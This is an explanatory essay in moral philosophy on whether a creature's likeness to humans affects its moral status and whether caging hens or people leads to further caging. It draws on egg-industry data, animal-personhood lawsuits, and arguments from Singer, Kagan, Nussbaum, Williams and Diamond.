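# Does it matter morally whether a creature is like us, and does caging one kind lead to caging another?

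## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

Most people give the suffering of a human more weight than the suffering of an animal, and moral philosophers disagree about whether they should. Two of the reasons are easy to confuse. One is that humans are like the people making the judgment in a way that matters morally. The other is that tolerating the caging of some humans makes it more likely that others will be caged too. Jacob Eliosoff presented both reasons together in *How much current animal suffering does longtermism let us ignore?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 April 2022. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

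Eliosoff wrote for longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. They reason that the future could hold vastly more lives than the present and that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, so a slight improvement to the long future could do more good than a large improvement today. Strong longtermism ranks effects on the far future above all others. Browning and Veit (2022), in *Longtermism and Animals*, describe longtermism in roughly this stronger sense, as the view that an action is right or wrong mainly because of its long-term effects. Neither version has to be about humans alone. *Animals and Longtermism* argues against making longtermism human-centred, because the course of the future will affect other animals too.

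The thought experiment goes like this. Picture millions of humans who spend their whole adult lives in the equivalent of battery cages, the small wire cages of the egg industry, and suppose that with some work other people could free them. Would a longtermist still stick to working on the far future? Eliosoff gives three possible answers:

- Yes. The far future outweighs the suffering of the caged humans, just as it outweighs the suffering of the hens.
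- No, because the suffering of the humans is unacceptable, and it differs from the suffering of the hens in some important way.
- No, because both are unacceptable, and both should get significant resources even if longtermism is right.

Eliosoff leans towards helping both the humans and the hens, and can see a case for putting the future ahead of both. He resists the view that the humans would merit resources and the hens do not. People who hold that view condemn an imaginary wrong and excuse a real one from which they benefit.

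In a reply to a commenter, Eliosoff called the question "a sanity check", which is fair, because it can only test whether a longtermist is consistent. A longtermist who would honestly leave millions of people in cages for the sake of the future passes, and this argument gives them no further reason to help the hens. One who would drop everything to help the people has to explain why the hens are different. It isn't enough to say that one human matters more than one hen, because Eliosoff agrees and already allows for this by replacing billions of hens with millions of humans, roughly one human for every thousand hens.

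### The cages and the hens in them

A conventional battery cage gives each hen about 430 to 450 square centimetres, less than the 624 covered by a sheet of A4 paper, according to Welfare Footprint, a research group that estimates how much pain farm animals experience. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* (2023) shows that this is too small for a hen to turn, preen or flap her wings. The cage often has no nest, and she cannot forage or bathe in dust. Caged hens often peck themselves and each other until they have wounds and bare skin, and farmers in many countries cut off part of the beak to prevent this. A hen lays around 300 eggs a year, compared with about a dozen for her wild ancestor, and the farmer has her killed after 12 to 18 months of laying.

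Some countries have replaced battery cages with "enriched" ones. In the European Union these must give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, a little more than an A4 sheet, along with a nest, a perch and some litter to scratch in.

Welfare Footprint estimates, according to Our World in Data, that cage-free hens spend 63% less time than caged hens in "disabling" pain, meaning pain bad enough to rule out any enjoyment. Hens in every system spend about three minutes of their lives in the most extreme pain, because it comes from things like infections and fractures during transport. The researchers stress that the evidence for these numbers has gaps. Cage-free hens still suffer from broken bones, which may even be more common where birds have room to collide with things.

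Most of the world's laying hens are in cages, as Rosado (2026) confirmed on 30 November 2026 in *Egg production kills more animals than beef, pork, and lamb combined*. Rosado also estimated that the egg industry kills around 14 billion chickens a year. About half are hens and half are male chicks, most of which hatcheries kill within hours of hatching.

The available figures support the thought experiment's "billions" of caged hens, but not a more precise count. Compassion in Food Business' *Egg Production* (2023), a fact sheet from an animal welfare campaign, gives 7.9 billion laying hens worldwide in 2020 and estimates that 84.2% of commercial hens live in cages. Multiplying the two gives about 6.7 billion, which is probably too high, since the 7.9 billion includes backyard hens and the 84.2% does not. Sustainable Food Business' coverage of a 2025 campaign report gives a lower figure of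 "more than four billion".

The use of cages varies widely by region. WATTAgNet's *How laying hens are kept around the world*, a 2022 trade article, describes conventional cages as dominant in Latin America and in Asia and Oceania, which together produced 73.9% of the world's eggs in 2020. *Cage-Free Egg Market Prevalence In Japan And Future Strategy* (Uehara-Cavalier, 2026) put cage-free eggs at 1.12% of Japan's market. The United States is about evenly split between caged and cage-free hens. Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* gives a national flock of 311 million in January 2026, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) estimated 148.8 million cage-free hens in June, which leaves about 160 million in cages. The European Union had around 135.2 million hens in enriched cages in 2025, according to official figures in FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to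 abandon cages* (2026).

| Region | Share in cages | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America (commercial farms) | 91.5% | 2022 estimate | Compassion in Food Business |
| Asia and Oceania (commercial farms) | 89.2% | 2022 estimate | Compassion in Food Business |
| Africa (commercial farms) | 60.7% | 2022 estimate | Compassion in Food Business |
| United States | about 52% | May 2026 | Iowa Egg Council |
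| European Union | 34.5% | 2025 | FarmingUK |

The European figure may fall much further. On 25 November 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission, which drafts EU law, had failed in its duty by not updating its timetable for proposing a cage ban (The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform*, 2026). The case came from a citizens' campaign with nearly 1.4 million signatures (Euronews, *Is Europe finally getting closer to banning caged farm animals?*, 2026). A leaked Commission draft would phase out cages for hens but could give existing producers until 2040. The UK has proposed a deadline of January 2032. Neither plan was final as of late November.

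### A moral claim and a causal claim

Eliosoff suggests three differences that could justify rescuing the humans and leaving the hens. First, hens might suffer so much less than humans that even a ratio of a thousand hens to one human is too generous to the hens. Second, caging humans might be worse because humans (or AI systems), unlike hens, will have a special role in shaping the future. The third suggestion, about likeness, is the most tentatively worded: "Maybe caging creatures that are 'like us' differs in important ways" from caging creatures "unlike us". For example, Eliosoff adds, allowing some humans to live in cages might make it "more likely future humans will be caged too", which would "(somehow?)" give longtermists more reason to care.

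The passage contains a moral claim, that a creature's likeness to us changes how much harm to it matters, and a causal claim, that one harm makes another more likely.

A being has moral status if its interests count in their own right. A car has no moral status, so someone who smashes it wrongs the owner, not the car. On some views moral status comes in degrees, so one being can have more of it than another. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers think it is enough for at least some moral status, since a creature that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. People mostly use the word as an accusation, by analogy with racism, but philosophers dispute whether speciesism is always unjustified.

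The claim that likeness matters morally means that the same amount of suffering can matter more in a human than in a hen. The relevant likeness might be membership of the human species or a set of abilities such as reasoning and self-awareness. People also use likeness as evidence of how much a creature suffers. They may be confident that a cage is terrible for a human, because they can imagine being in it, but much less sure what it is like for a hen. Using likeness this way does not imply that a given amount of suffering matters more in a human.

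Whether caging one kind of creature leads to caging another is a causal question that history, criminology and psychology can, at least in principle, test. Their evidence could not settle the moral question of whether it matters that a creature is like us.

Either claim can be true without the other. If a hundred people were caged on an island that nobody else would ever visit or hear about, caging them would lead to no further caging. Someone who accepts the moral claim would still think it worse than caging a hundred hens who suffer just as much. Someone who accepts equal consideration, the principle that similar interests get equal weight whoever has them, rejects the moral claim. But they might still think that governments which get away with caging people tend to do it again, and might want to deal with human cages first for that reason alone.

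A little arithmetic shows where each claim enters. Let D be the direct harm of caging some group, L the size of a possible later harm, and p the amount by which the caging raises the probability of that later harm. The expected harm is then:

D + p × L

The moral claim is about the weights that go into D and L, and the causal claim is about p. To use invented numbers, if caging a million people raises the chance that a later society cages a billion by one percentage point, the expected addition is ten million caged people, ten times the original harm. If the increase is a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected addition is only 100,000 people, a tenth of the original harm.

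This is why the causal claim should interest longtermists in particular. For them L can stretch over centuries, so even a small p could outweigh everything that happens to the people in the cages today. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate of p, and Eliosoff admits with "(somehow?)" that the post does not have one.

### Four routes from one harm to another

The post mentions only the possibility that caging humans leads to more caging of humans. Once animals are in the picture, there are four routes to consider:

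- Humans to humans: a society that cages some people becomes more likely to cage others.
- Animals to humans: people who get used to harming animals become more willing to harm people.
- Animals to animals: cages for hens lead to more cages for hens, or to cages for some other species.
- Humans to animals: a society that has grown hard towards people in cages cares even less about animals in them.

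Where the effect crosses from one kind of creature to another, the usual word is spillover.

Evidence that caging humans leads to caging more humans would not be enough to justify putting caged humans first, because the argument is a comparison. Caging humans has to lead to more further harm in total than caging animals does. If hen cages perpetuate themselves as effectively as human cages would, the causal claim may give little reason to treat the two cases differently. And if caging animals turned out to contribute strongly to caging humans, even someone who cared only about humans would have a reason to get hens out of cages.

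The egg industry is a small example of the animal-to-animal route. Under the leaked European draft, as FarmingUK describes it, new or refurbished egg units would have to be cage-free within one year of the law taking effect, while existing cage producers would have twelve years to convert. Existing producers presumably get the extra eleven years because they have already paid for their cages. Past investment is enough to keep birds in cages for longer, even if nobody's attitude to hens gets worse.

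We also can't assume that p is positive. A harm can provoke a reaction that makes later harms less likely, and battery cages provoked one. In 1964 Ruth Harrison attacked intensive farming in the book *Animal Machines*, and the British government responded by appointing a committee. The committee's 1965 report, the Brambell Report, found that the cages severely restricted hens' normal behaviour and left them unable to stretch their wings, as Zootecnica International's *Housing systems in laying hen husbandry* recounts. The EU agreed to ban battery cages in 1999, and the ban took effect in 2012. The reaction was slow, taking 47 years from the report to the ban, and many producers moved their hens into enriched cages.

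## Do human-like abilities give a creature higher moral status?

Adult humans usually know that they exist over time. They make plans, talk to each other and ask themselves whether they have good reasons for what they do. Hens do little or none of this, as far as anyone can tell. Some philosophers think such abilities give a creature a higher moral status. If so, being like humans in these ways would matter morally, whatever the creature's species. In this debate a "person" is any being with self-awareness and reason, which may include chimpanzees but excludes newborn babies.

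Other people hold that being human matters in itself, whatever a particular human can do, and they need a different defence.

### Equal consideration

The philosopher Peter Singer, the best-known opponent of ranking creatures by their abilities, attacked speciesism in the 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer restated the book's argument that speciesism is common and resembles racism and sexism in important respects. Singer argues instead for giving similar interests equal consideration.

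Equal consideration does not require treating hens and humans alike, since a hen has no interest in learning to read. Nor does it imply that a hen's life is worth as much as a person's. Someone who believes in equal consideration can say that killing a woman of thirty is worse than killing a hen, because the woman loses the career she was training for and everything else she was looking forward to, while the hen probably has no comparable hopes to lose.

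If the woman and the hen each break a leg, though, and the pain is equally bad and lasts equally long, the hen's pain counts just as much. The woman's abilities may well change how much she suffers, since she can worry about losing her job but can also understand that her leg will heal. Once we have allowed for these effects, giving the hen's pain any less weight would violate equal consideration.

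Much of the harm of a battery cage is pain and frustration. A human in an equivalent cage would also lose an education, a family and a working life, so caging one human is worse than caging one hen even if we give their interests equal consideration. Eliosoff's ratio of roughly a thousand hens to one human allows for large differences of this kind.

Singer's principle covers only sentient beings. The philosopher Shelly Kagan questioned that limit in "What's Wrong With Speciesism", the essay that Singer was answering. Kagan thinks a plant obviously has an interest in getting water, so Singer too leaves out some interests, with only an intuition to justify it. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, doubts that plants have interests. Neglecting a car that needs oil damages the car but does not harm it, and the same may be true of neglecting a plant.

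### Counting by degrees

Singer holds that everyone who counts morally has the same status, a view Kagan calls unitarianism. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan defends the rival view, hierarchy, on which people count for more than animals and some animals count for more than others. Kagan does not offer hierarchy as an excuse for factory farming, and thinks both sides should regard our present treatment of animals as an atrocity.

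A creature's status, for Kagan, depends on its own features and not on its species. Two of the main ones are how much well-being it is capable of and how much agency it has, meaning roughly its ability to set goals and pursue them. To find out how much a benefit or harm counts, we can multiply the change in well-being by the creature's status:

moral value = well-being × status

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has a status of 1 and a hen has a status of 0.05, and that an injury reduces the well-being of each by 10 units. The person's injury counts for 10 × 1 = 10 and the hen's for 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so injuries to twenty hens count as much as an injury to one person. A unitarian would count the hen's injury as 10, the same as the person's.

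If a hen has 0.05 times the moral status of a human and suffers as much from being caged, a thousand caged hens count as much as fifty caged humans. If each hen suffers only a tenth as much, they still count as much as five. At that level of suffering, a hen's status would have to fall to 0.01 for the thousand hens to count only as much as one caged human. Accepting a hierarchy of moral status therefore justifies leaving the hens caged only if we also assign a very low value to their status, their suffering, or both.

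One of Kagan's arguments for hierarchy is based on fairness. Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. A mouse has far less well-being in its life than almost any human, so if mice and humans have equal status, we should often help the mouse first. Kagan finds this implausible and concludes that the mouse has a weaker claim to a fair share. Kagan also argues from rights. Most people think it is wrong to kill one human to save another, but not to kill a fish to save a human. If fish and humans had equally strong rights, both killings would be wrong.

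A unitarian can answer that these intuitions are poor evidence. Most of us grew up in societies that eat fish and poison mice, and we would have to change a great deal if we decided that fish and mice counted equally with humans, so we have a motive to find the idea absurd. Kagan's sum may also count the same thing twice. A human's greater capacity for well-being already makes the possible loss larger, and it then also raises the status by which we multiply that loss.

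A hierarchy of moral status is a problem among humans too, because their abilities differ. If agency raises status, a brilliant planner should outrank a scatterbrained one. Kagan avoids this by arguing that moral rules have to suit people's limited minds and motives. Nobody could keep track of a separate status for every individual, so he says we should use a few levels, perhaps five or six, and put all ordinary people on the same one. On some moral theories these levels really exist, and on others they are a useful fiction. This makes ordinary people equal, but people who believe in human equality usually have a better reason for it than convenience.

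### Humans who lack the abilities

Some humans have no more self-awareness or reason than some animals do. This is true of newborn babies and of adults with the most severe cognitive impairments. The argument from species overlap uses this fact against anyone who bases status on abilities:

1. Higher moral status comes from abilities such as self-awareness and reason.
2. Some humans have these abilities to no greater degree than some animals.
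3. So those humans have no higher moral status than those animals.

Most people cannot accept the conclusion. If everyone in the imaginary cages had a severe cognitive impairment, few of us would feel less urgency about getting them out. This suggests that abilities are not the real reason most people put the caged humans first. Philosophers who use this argument on behalf of animals want us to treat animals better, or to admit that our preference for humans rests on something other than abilities. They don't want anyone to treat impaired humans worse.

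Babies are the easier case, because most of them will become persons. DeGrazia considers the problem most acute for humans who never have been persons and never can be. Kagan's answer is modal personism, where "modal" refers to what is or was possible. A woman whose brain stopped developing normally before birth is not a person, but she could have been one if her development had gone better. A hen could never have been a person, because of her genes. Kagan proposes that the woman's lost possibility gives her a higher status than an animal with the same abilities. The possibility can be more or less remote, so someone who came closer to being a person might count for more.

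Kagan offered the view tentatively and acknowledged a case that is awkward for it. Some humans might have a genetic condition that prevents personhood and is so basic to who they are that they could not have existed without it. These humans could never have been persons, and Kagan's intuition is that their moral status would be no higher than that of an animal with similar abilities.

DeGrazia doubts that a lost possibility can affect anyone's status. A football team gets no points for narrowly missing a field goal, even though its fans have more to regret than if the ball had gone far wide. DeGrazia then compares two infants who will never feel or know anything because they were born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness. In one, something went wrong in the womb, while the other's genes ruled out a normal brain from the start. Kagan's view gives the first infant a higher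 status than the second, who may have none.

Another reply, from McMahan's *On ‘Modal Personism’*, is that Kagan's official definition is arbitrary because it covers only those who have lost the chance to become persons. If a lost possibility raises someone's status, one that is still open should raise it at least as much. But then a foetus late in pregnancy, which could soon become a person, might count for more than a severely impaired adult with similar abilities. A late abortion might be worse than killing the adult, which McMahan expects most people to find highly counterintuitive.

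McMahan also argues, more controversially, that each of us is essentially a conscious mind rather than a human organism. If so, a body that never had the capacity for consciousness could not have been one of us. McMahan thinks most severely impaired humans lost the physical basis for personhood before they became conscious, so they could not have been persons. Kagan's view would then apply to few of the people it was meant to protect.

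Both critics imagine a genetic treatment that slowly gives a dog the mind of a person. If this treatment were available, any ordinary dog could become a person, or could have become one. DeGrazia adds that dogs would then have higher moral status than humans whose genes ruled out personhood. A defender might reply that a foetus's potential comes from within and the dog's from outside, but McMahan considers this only a difference of degree.

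The dog case seems to be the most serious problem. Kagan wanted to explain what is special about humans, but his explanation would stop working once someone invented the treatment, even if no dog had received it. It is hard to believe that the invention alone would make an untreated dog's pain matter more.

Singer complains that the idea is old. Defenders of natural law ethics have often claimed that a being's interests count for more if typical adults of its species are persons, and critics have written a great deal in reply. DeGrazia, by contrast, credits Kagan with something original. The two stress different parts of the view, since DeGrazia's objections are mostly about what was possible for a particular individual, while Singer describes a view about what is normal for a species. Someone who gives up the claim about individuals can still make the claim about species, but then the impaired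 woman's status no longer comes from any ability that she has or could have had.

### Taking likeness to court

The American lawyer Steven Wise tried to get courts to recognise the moral status of human-like animals. In *Rattling the Cage* (2000), and later as leader of the Nonhuman Rights Project, he argued that some animals are so like humans that it is irrational for the law to class them as things. He began with chimpanzees and bonobos and later included the other great apes, elephants, whales and dolphins (Nussbaum 2017, *Working with and for Animals*). His evidence was that these animals are aware of themselves, have cultures and can think about their own future.

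The group's main tool is habeas corpus, an old procedure that lets a court make a jailer justify holding a prisoner. It is available only to a "person", so a court that used it to free an animal would be treating the animal as a legal person.

Two of the group's early cases concerned the chimpanzees Tommy, kept in a small cage on a used trailer lot in New York State, and Kiko, kept in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. Fahey (2026) writes in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* that the group presented statements from leading primatologists on how closely chimpanzees resemble humans. The group objected to keeping the chimpanzees captive at all and wanted them moved to a sanctuary, but it did not accuse their owners of cruelty.

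An appeals court rejected Tommy's case in 2014 because chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties". The species overlap objection applies to this argument from ability, since a baby cannot bear legal duties either. Fahey, then a judge on New York's highest court, wrote a separate opinion on Tommy's case in 2018. The same court ruled against an elephant called Happy in 2022, after Fahey had retired, with two judges dissenting at length. Fahey still argues that an animal's right to liberty should depend on its autonomy and capacity for self-determination, which is close to Kagan's idea that agency raises status.

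More recent rulings have mostly set abilities aside. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elephants in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the ABA Journal reported. In the court's view, other animals lack the human right to liberty "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be", a line that Elizabeth Stein, the Nonhuman Rights Project's litigation director, quoted in an email to supporters. The court also noted that judges had denied all of the group's habeas petitions, according to the law firm Duane Morris' blog post *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons*.

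The group has kept losing in 2026. In July, Michigan's highest court refused to hear an appeal on behalf of chimpanzees in a zoo (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). One judge, Elizabeth Welch, would have heard it because of scientific evidence that chimpanzees can "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn" (quoted in Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*). On 5 October, a Pennsylvania appeals court refused habeas corpus, also known as the Great Writ, to five more elephants. Judge Kunselman (2026) wrote in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, "Chattels [movable property] have no right to the Great Writ."

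On November 9, the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court heard arguments in a still-open case about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who have spent decades at the Honolulu Zoo. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reports that they share a 1.5-acre enclosure, and that the group seeking their release wants them in a sanctuary closer in size to the 6,400 acres they could roam in the wild. For now, the group is asking only for a hearing on whether they can go free.

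These defeats do not show that Wise was wrong about the animals. The trial judge in Pennsylvania called elephants "extraordinary nonhumans" and praised the group's goal, but concluded that "person" in the state's habeas corpus law does not cover them and that any change was best left to the legislature. A ruling on the legal meaning of "person" also does not settle who has moral status. Pennsylvania's general legal definition of the word includes corporations, but hardly anyone thinks a corporation's interests count in their own right.

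### Nussbaum's objections

Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, also wants animals to have legal rights, but rejects what she calls Wise's "So Like Us" approach. Her main complaint is that it keeps the old idea of a ladder of nature with humans at the top, and only moves a few more species up near us. She sees no such ladder. Humans do best at language and IQ tests, which humans invented, while birds are far better at remembering distant places and dogs hear sounds we can't.

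This is a good reason to distrust anyone who ranks whole species from lowest to highest. It is a weaker objection to Kagan, whose view doesn't require humans to be best at everything. His view requires only that agency and the capacity for well-being affect how much a creature counts, while a sense of smell does not. Nussbaum's examples don't refute that, but they do give Kagan reason to explain why agency should raise a creature's status, when a unitarian could say that it just gives the creature more interests to consider.

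Nussbaum also objects that Wise's approach does nothing for pigs and chickens. If apes get rights because they resemble us, advocates will need a quite different reason for hens, and she expects people to notice the "bait and switch". Wise did hope to help other animals eventually and called the first cases an opening salvo. Nussbaum's objection is a strong criticism of his strategy, especially for anyone worried about billions of caged hens, but it doesn't refute the claim that human-like abilities give a creature higher moral status. Someone who thinks apes have a higher status than hens will see nothing wrong with treating them differently, and hens still count morally on a graded view like Kagan's.

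*Unlocking the Cage*, a 2016 film about Wise's work, dwells on apes that use sign language, including a gorilla that signs "sad" while watching a film of a child saying goodbye to its family. Nussbaum calls this a "pet trick". Apes can learn to sign, but as far as she knows they don't use signs among themselves, and they have plenty of their own ways to show emotion. She is objecting to the kind of evidence used, and Wise's side can answer this objection by studying animals in the wild. Fahey's brief for Mari and Vaigai cites long-term research on the wild elephants of Amboseli in Kenya.

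In McCordick's interview *Martha Nussbaum's Case for Animal Rights*, Nussbaum denies that likeness to us is a good reason to treat any being well or badly. Taken literally, that seems right, and Kagan could agree. If self-awareness and agency matter, they matter in anyone who has them, and Kagan accepts that beings with far greater abilities than ours would count for more than we do. Humans would then be a convenient example of a creature with high status, and resembling them would not matter in itself. Nussbaum's objections to Wise don't settle whether the abilities themselves raise status.

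Nussbaum's own proposal is the capabilities approach, which she first developed for humans with the economist Amartya Sen and which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. She lists ten central capabilities, including health, freedom of movement, emotional attachments and play, and argues that a just society must secure a minimum level of each for everyone. For animals, she wants a separate list for each species, based on how that species lives. Elephants, for example, need a herd led by females, and dolphins need a large pod. On this view, a creature's abilities affect what we owe it but don't give it higher or lower moral status than other creatures.

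Nussbaum finds a model in a 2016 ruling by a US appeals court against a Navy sonar programme. The judges pointed out that the noise could stop whales from feeding and communicating, and separate them from their calves. They did not give whales the right to sue, ask how human they were, or require evidence of physical pain. A battery cage would fail a similar test because it prevents so much of a hen's normal behaviour.

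She thinks her approach also improves on Singer's, because he belongs to the utilitarian tradition, which judges actions by the total or average of pleasure and pain. That standard guarantees no minimum for any individual, so enough human enjoyment could in principle outweigh the torment of animals. Utilitarians can also overlook a loss that causes no pain, as when an animal raised in captivity doesn't long for a life it has never known.

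Minimum levels are less useful for comparing the caged humans with the caged hens. Both are far below any reasonable minimum, so Nussbaum can say that both suffer an injustice, but a rescuer with limited money could not use this to decide how many hens' cages to open before opening one human's.

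## Does being human matter in itself?

Someone who frees caged humans before caged hens probably won't test anyone's ability to reason first. If asked why the humans come first, they would say "Because they're human", and most people would think that was enough. In this debate, humanism is the view that being human is itself a reason for greater concern or stronger rights. It is unrelated to the atheist movement of the same name.

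Views that base moral status on ability have trouble accounting for newborn babies and adults with severe cognitive impairments. Humanism includes them easily because they are as human as anyone else. But many people once thought "because he's white" was a perfectly good reason to treat someone as mattering more, and humanists have to explain why "because he's human" is a better one.

### Partiality and status

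Suppose two children are drowning and the mother of one has a single lifebelt. She will throw it to her own child, and few people would blame her. She needn't think the other child matters less, and she would expect the other mother to save her own child too. This is partiality, and it depends on her relationship to the child. If her child had a higher moral status, the other mother and any stranger would also have a reason to save that child first.

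In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) applies this distinction to species by imagining Martians who understand morality. If being human gives a creature a higher status, the Martians have to respect that status in every human, including those whose minds are no more developed than an animal's. If it only gives humans a reason to look after one another, the Martians don't share that reason. They might still leave a severely impaired woman alone for the sake of people who care about her, much as we leave other people's pets alone. But partiality can't explain why most of us think that a Martian who hurt her would be wronging *her*.

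Several philosophers have argued that belonging to the human species gives a creature moral status. They say that reason is part of human nature, so a woman who will never be able to reason still has a rational nature and the status that goes with it. McMahan replies that what is typical of a kind need not be part of the nature of every member. In his example, all humans are born sinful and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, except for one woman whom God made without sin and who has never heard of Jesus. If whatever is typical of humans were part of her nature, God ought to send her to hell. Most people would expect a just God to judge her by what she herself is like. McMahan suspects that we like the argument from human nature because we normally use it only to raise someone's status. Anyone who thinks it can raise status but not lower it needs to explain why.

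### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams made a more modest claim in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003. He argues that human life is important from our own point of view, and it is hardly surprising that humans matter more to us. He denies that humans matter more to the universe, because it has no point of view and so nothing matters to it. Even people who feel that we are too tiny to matter, he thinks, are assuming that the universe has a standard of importance, which we fail to meet.

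Williams's opponents want a better reason than "it's a human being", and usually suggest self-awareness or rationality. Williams asks why those should count when being human does not. One possible answer is that our whole way of life depends on them, but we also rely on the idea of a human being all the time when we decide what we may do. Another is that the world is simply better for containing rational beings. This returns us to the idea that our talents are "being cheered on by the universe", which could just as well favour insects.

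This doesn't affect Singer's view, which gives weight to suffering and not to cleverness. Utilitarians often explain that idea with an ideal observer, who knows of all the suffering in the world and takes it on equally. Williams doubts that they have ever seriously imagined being this observer. He says that a few seconds of it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that the observer would take in everyone's pleasures as well. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams by arguing that an observer who at all resembled a person would be in too much torment for the pleasures to help. Grau may be right, but equal consideration doesn't need such an observer, since a nurse can judge that two patients' pain is equally urgent without feeling either.

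Williams ends with a story about aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, while others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", which appeals to loyalty to one's species. Williams argues that we already use this ethical idea whenever we give people special consideration because they are people. We seldom notice it, because no other animal on Earth can make the same appeal on behalf of its own species.

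In Williams's harder case, the aliens, who are fair and know our history well, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they have removed us. Someone who regards all loyalty to species as prejudice might have to agree with them. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" Singer answers, in a passage Grau quotes, that he is on the side that does what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair judge could reach such a verdict, but if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should accept it.

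Few people will want to agree with Singer here, but their reason need not be loyalty to their species. If the aliens were planning to remove another intelligent species on a distant planet, we would probably object to that too. Its members want to go on living and to run their own lives, and anyone can object on those grounds.

### Diamond on why we don't eat the dead

Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, begins with the fact that we don't eat our dead, even when someone has died in a car accident and the meat would be good. She says arguments like Singer's can't explain this, because the dead don't suffer and eating them wouldn't require killing anyone. People would be upset at the thought that someone might eat them after they die, but only because of what it already means to eat a person. A vegetarian who objects only to killing and cruelty should be happy to eat a cow killed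 by lightning.

Diamond's explanation is that we think of a person as "not something to eat". We also give people names instead of numbers, and hold a funeral for a baby who lived two days but not for a puppy. In her view, these practices and our duties to one another help form our idea of a human being. We don't first discover what humans are and then work out that we owe them these things. If she is right, "human being" is a moral idea from the start, and looking for a biological fact to justify it is a mistake. A blog from the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics describes a similar argument by Kipke, who thinks that when we see a human being we already see someone who belongs to our community.

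A biologist could not find any of this by examining a human body, but that wouldn't worry Diamond. Crary explains in *Animals* that Diamond thinks people need certain developed sensitivities to recognise what ethical concepts pick out.

Customs can be unjust, though, and Diamond raises the example of slavery. People in a slave society also learn what masters and slaves are from the way everyone lives. She denies that her account justifies slavery, because slaveholders still recognise slaves as people and hold back part of the response that normally goes with that recognition. For example, a hard-headed slaveholder would think his neighbour a fool for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but would think he had lost his mind if he freed his cows.

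The example is convincing about slaveholders. It helps less with animals, because Diamond also says that we learn the difference between humans and animals partly by sitting at a table where we eat animals, and this custom might be unjust too. McMahan, whom Grau quotes, asks whether customs like our funerals count against his theory or the reverse. Diamond's examples can't settle that, but they show that people who say "human" are rarely thinking of chromosomes.

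### Why species and not race?

Kieran Setiya goes further than Williams. In *Humanism* (2018) he argues that we have a reason to care about humans that doesn't apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. On his view, people with severe cognitive disabilities from birth have the same worth as everyone else. According to Figdor, in *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, Setiya uses a non-biological concept of the human to include these people without favouring a genome. He also doesn't need modal personism, which would make a disabled person's status depend on whether they could have developed normally.

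Setiya thinks that humanism "is the ground of the most compelling objections" to racism, rather than a view that resembles it. When a campaigner against slavery says that a slave is as human as his master, the argument works only if being human matters. Humanists object that racists draw a line between people who share what counts, which is being human.

But another good explanation of what is wrong with racism is that Black and white people have the same kinds of hopes and feel the same kinds of pain, and skin colour has nothing to do with either. This explanation also covers beings who aren't human. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet recalls a science-fiction story in which pupils on Earth abuse a teacher from Mars, who has a mind exactly like a human's but a different kind of body. What they do to him looks very much like racism.

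Jaquet's own argument against speciesism has two premises:

1. We should give equal weight to the equal interests of beings who differ only in "merely biological" properties, meaning features of the body, such as skin colour, that imply nothing about the mind.
2. Belonging to the human species is a merely biological property.

It follows that we should give equal weight to the equal interests of humans and other animals. Singer starts from this principle, but Jaquet points out that humanists reject it, so an argument based on it won't persuade them.

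Parenthood is partly biological and most people think it matters, but Jaquet argues that it is not an exception to the first premise, because it matters as a social bond. For example, it would be wrong for a couple with one adopted child and one biological child to favour the biological child because of the genes. McMahan concludes that sharing a species is most like sharing a race. He argues that it is not a close relationship like a parent's with a child, and that it differs from sharing a culture because the most severely impaired humans can't share our values.

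Grau rejects the second premise. He says humanists don't use "human" to mean the biological species, since people had the idea of a human being long before anyone knew about genes. He discusses a thought experiment from the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu, in which we find out that half the people around us are based on silicon rather than carbon. Savulescu expects that we wouldn't much mind, and infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks we would still regard them all as human.

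Jaquet objects that defining "human" as a member of the human community leaves out people who live in complete isolation. This seems too quick as a reply to Diamond, because we would still give such a person a name and a funeral.

Figdor raises a harder problem, which is that people using the everyday idea of the human have often treated non-white people, disabled people and deformed babies as less than human. Humanists will say that this was a mistake, but they need to say what the mistake was about. If it was about which species these people belonged to, the concept is biological after all. If it was about what they could think and feel, then mental abilities are what count, and the most severely impaired people lose their protection again. Diamond could answer that there was no mistake, because the people who excluded others knew quite well that they were dealing with human beings. That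 may be true of slaveholders, but it is harder to believe of everyone who has thought of a disabled child as a demon.

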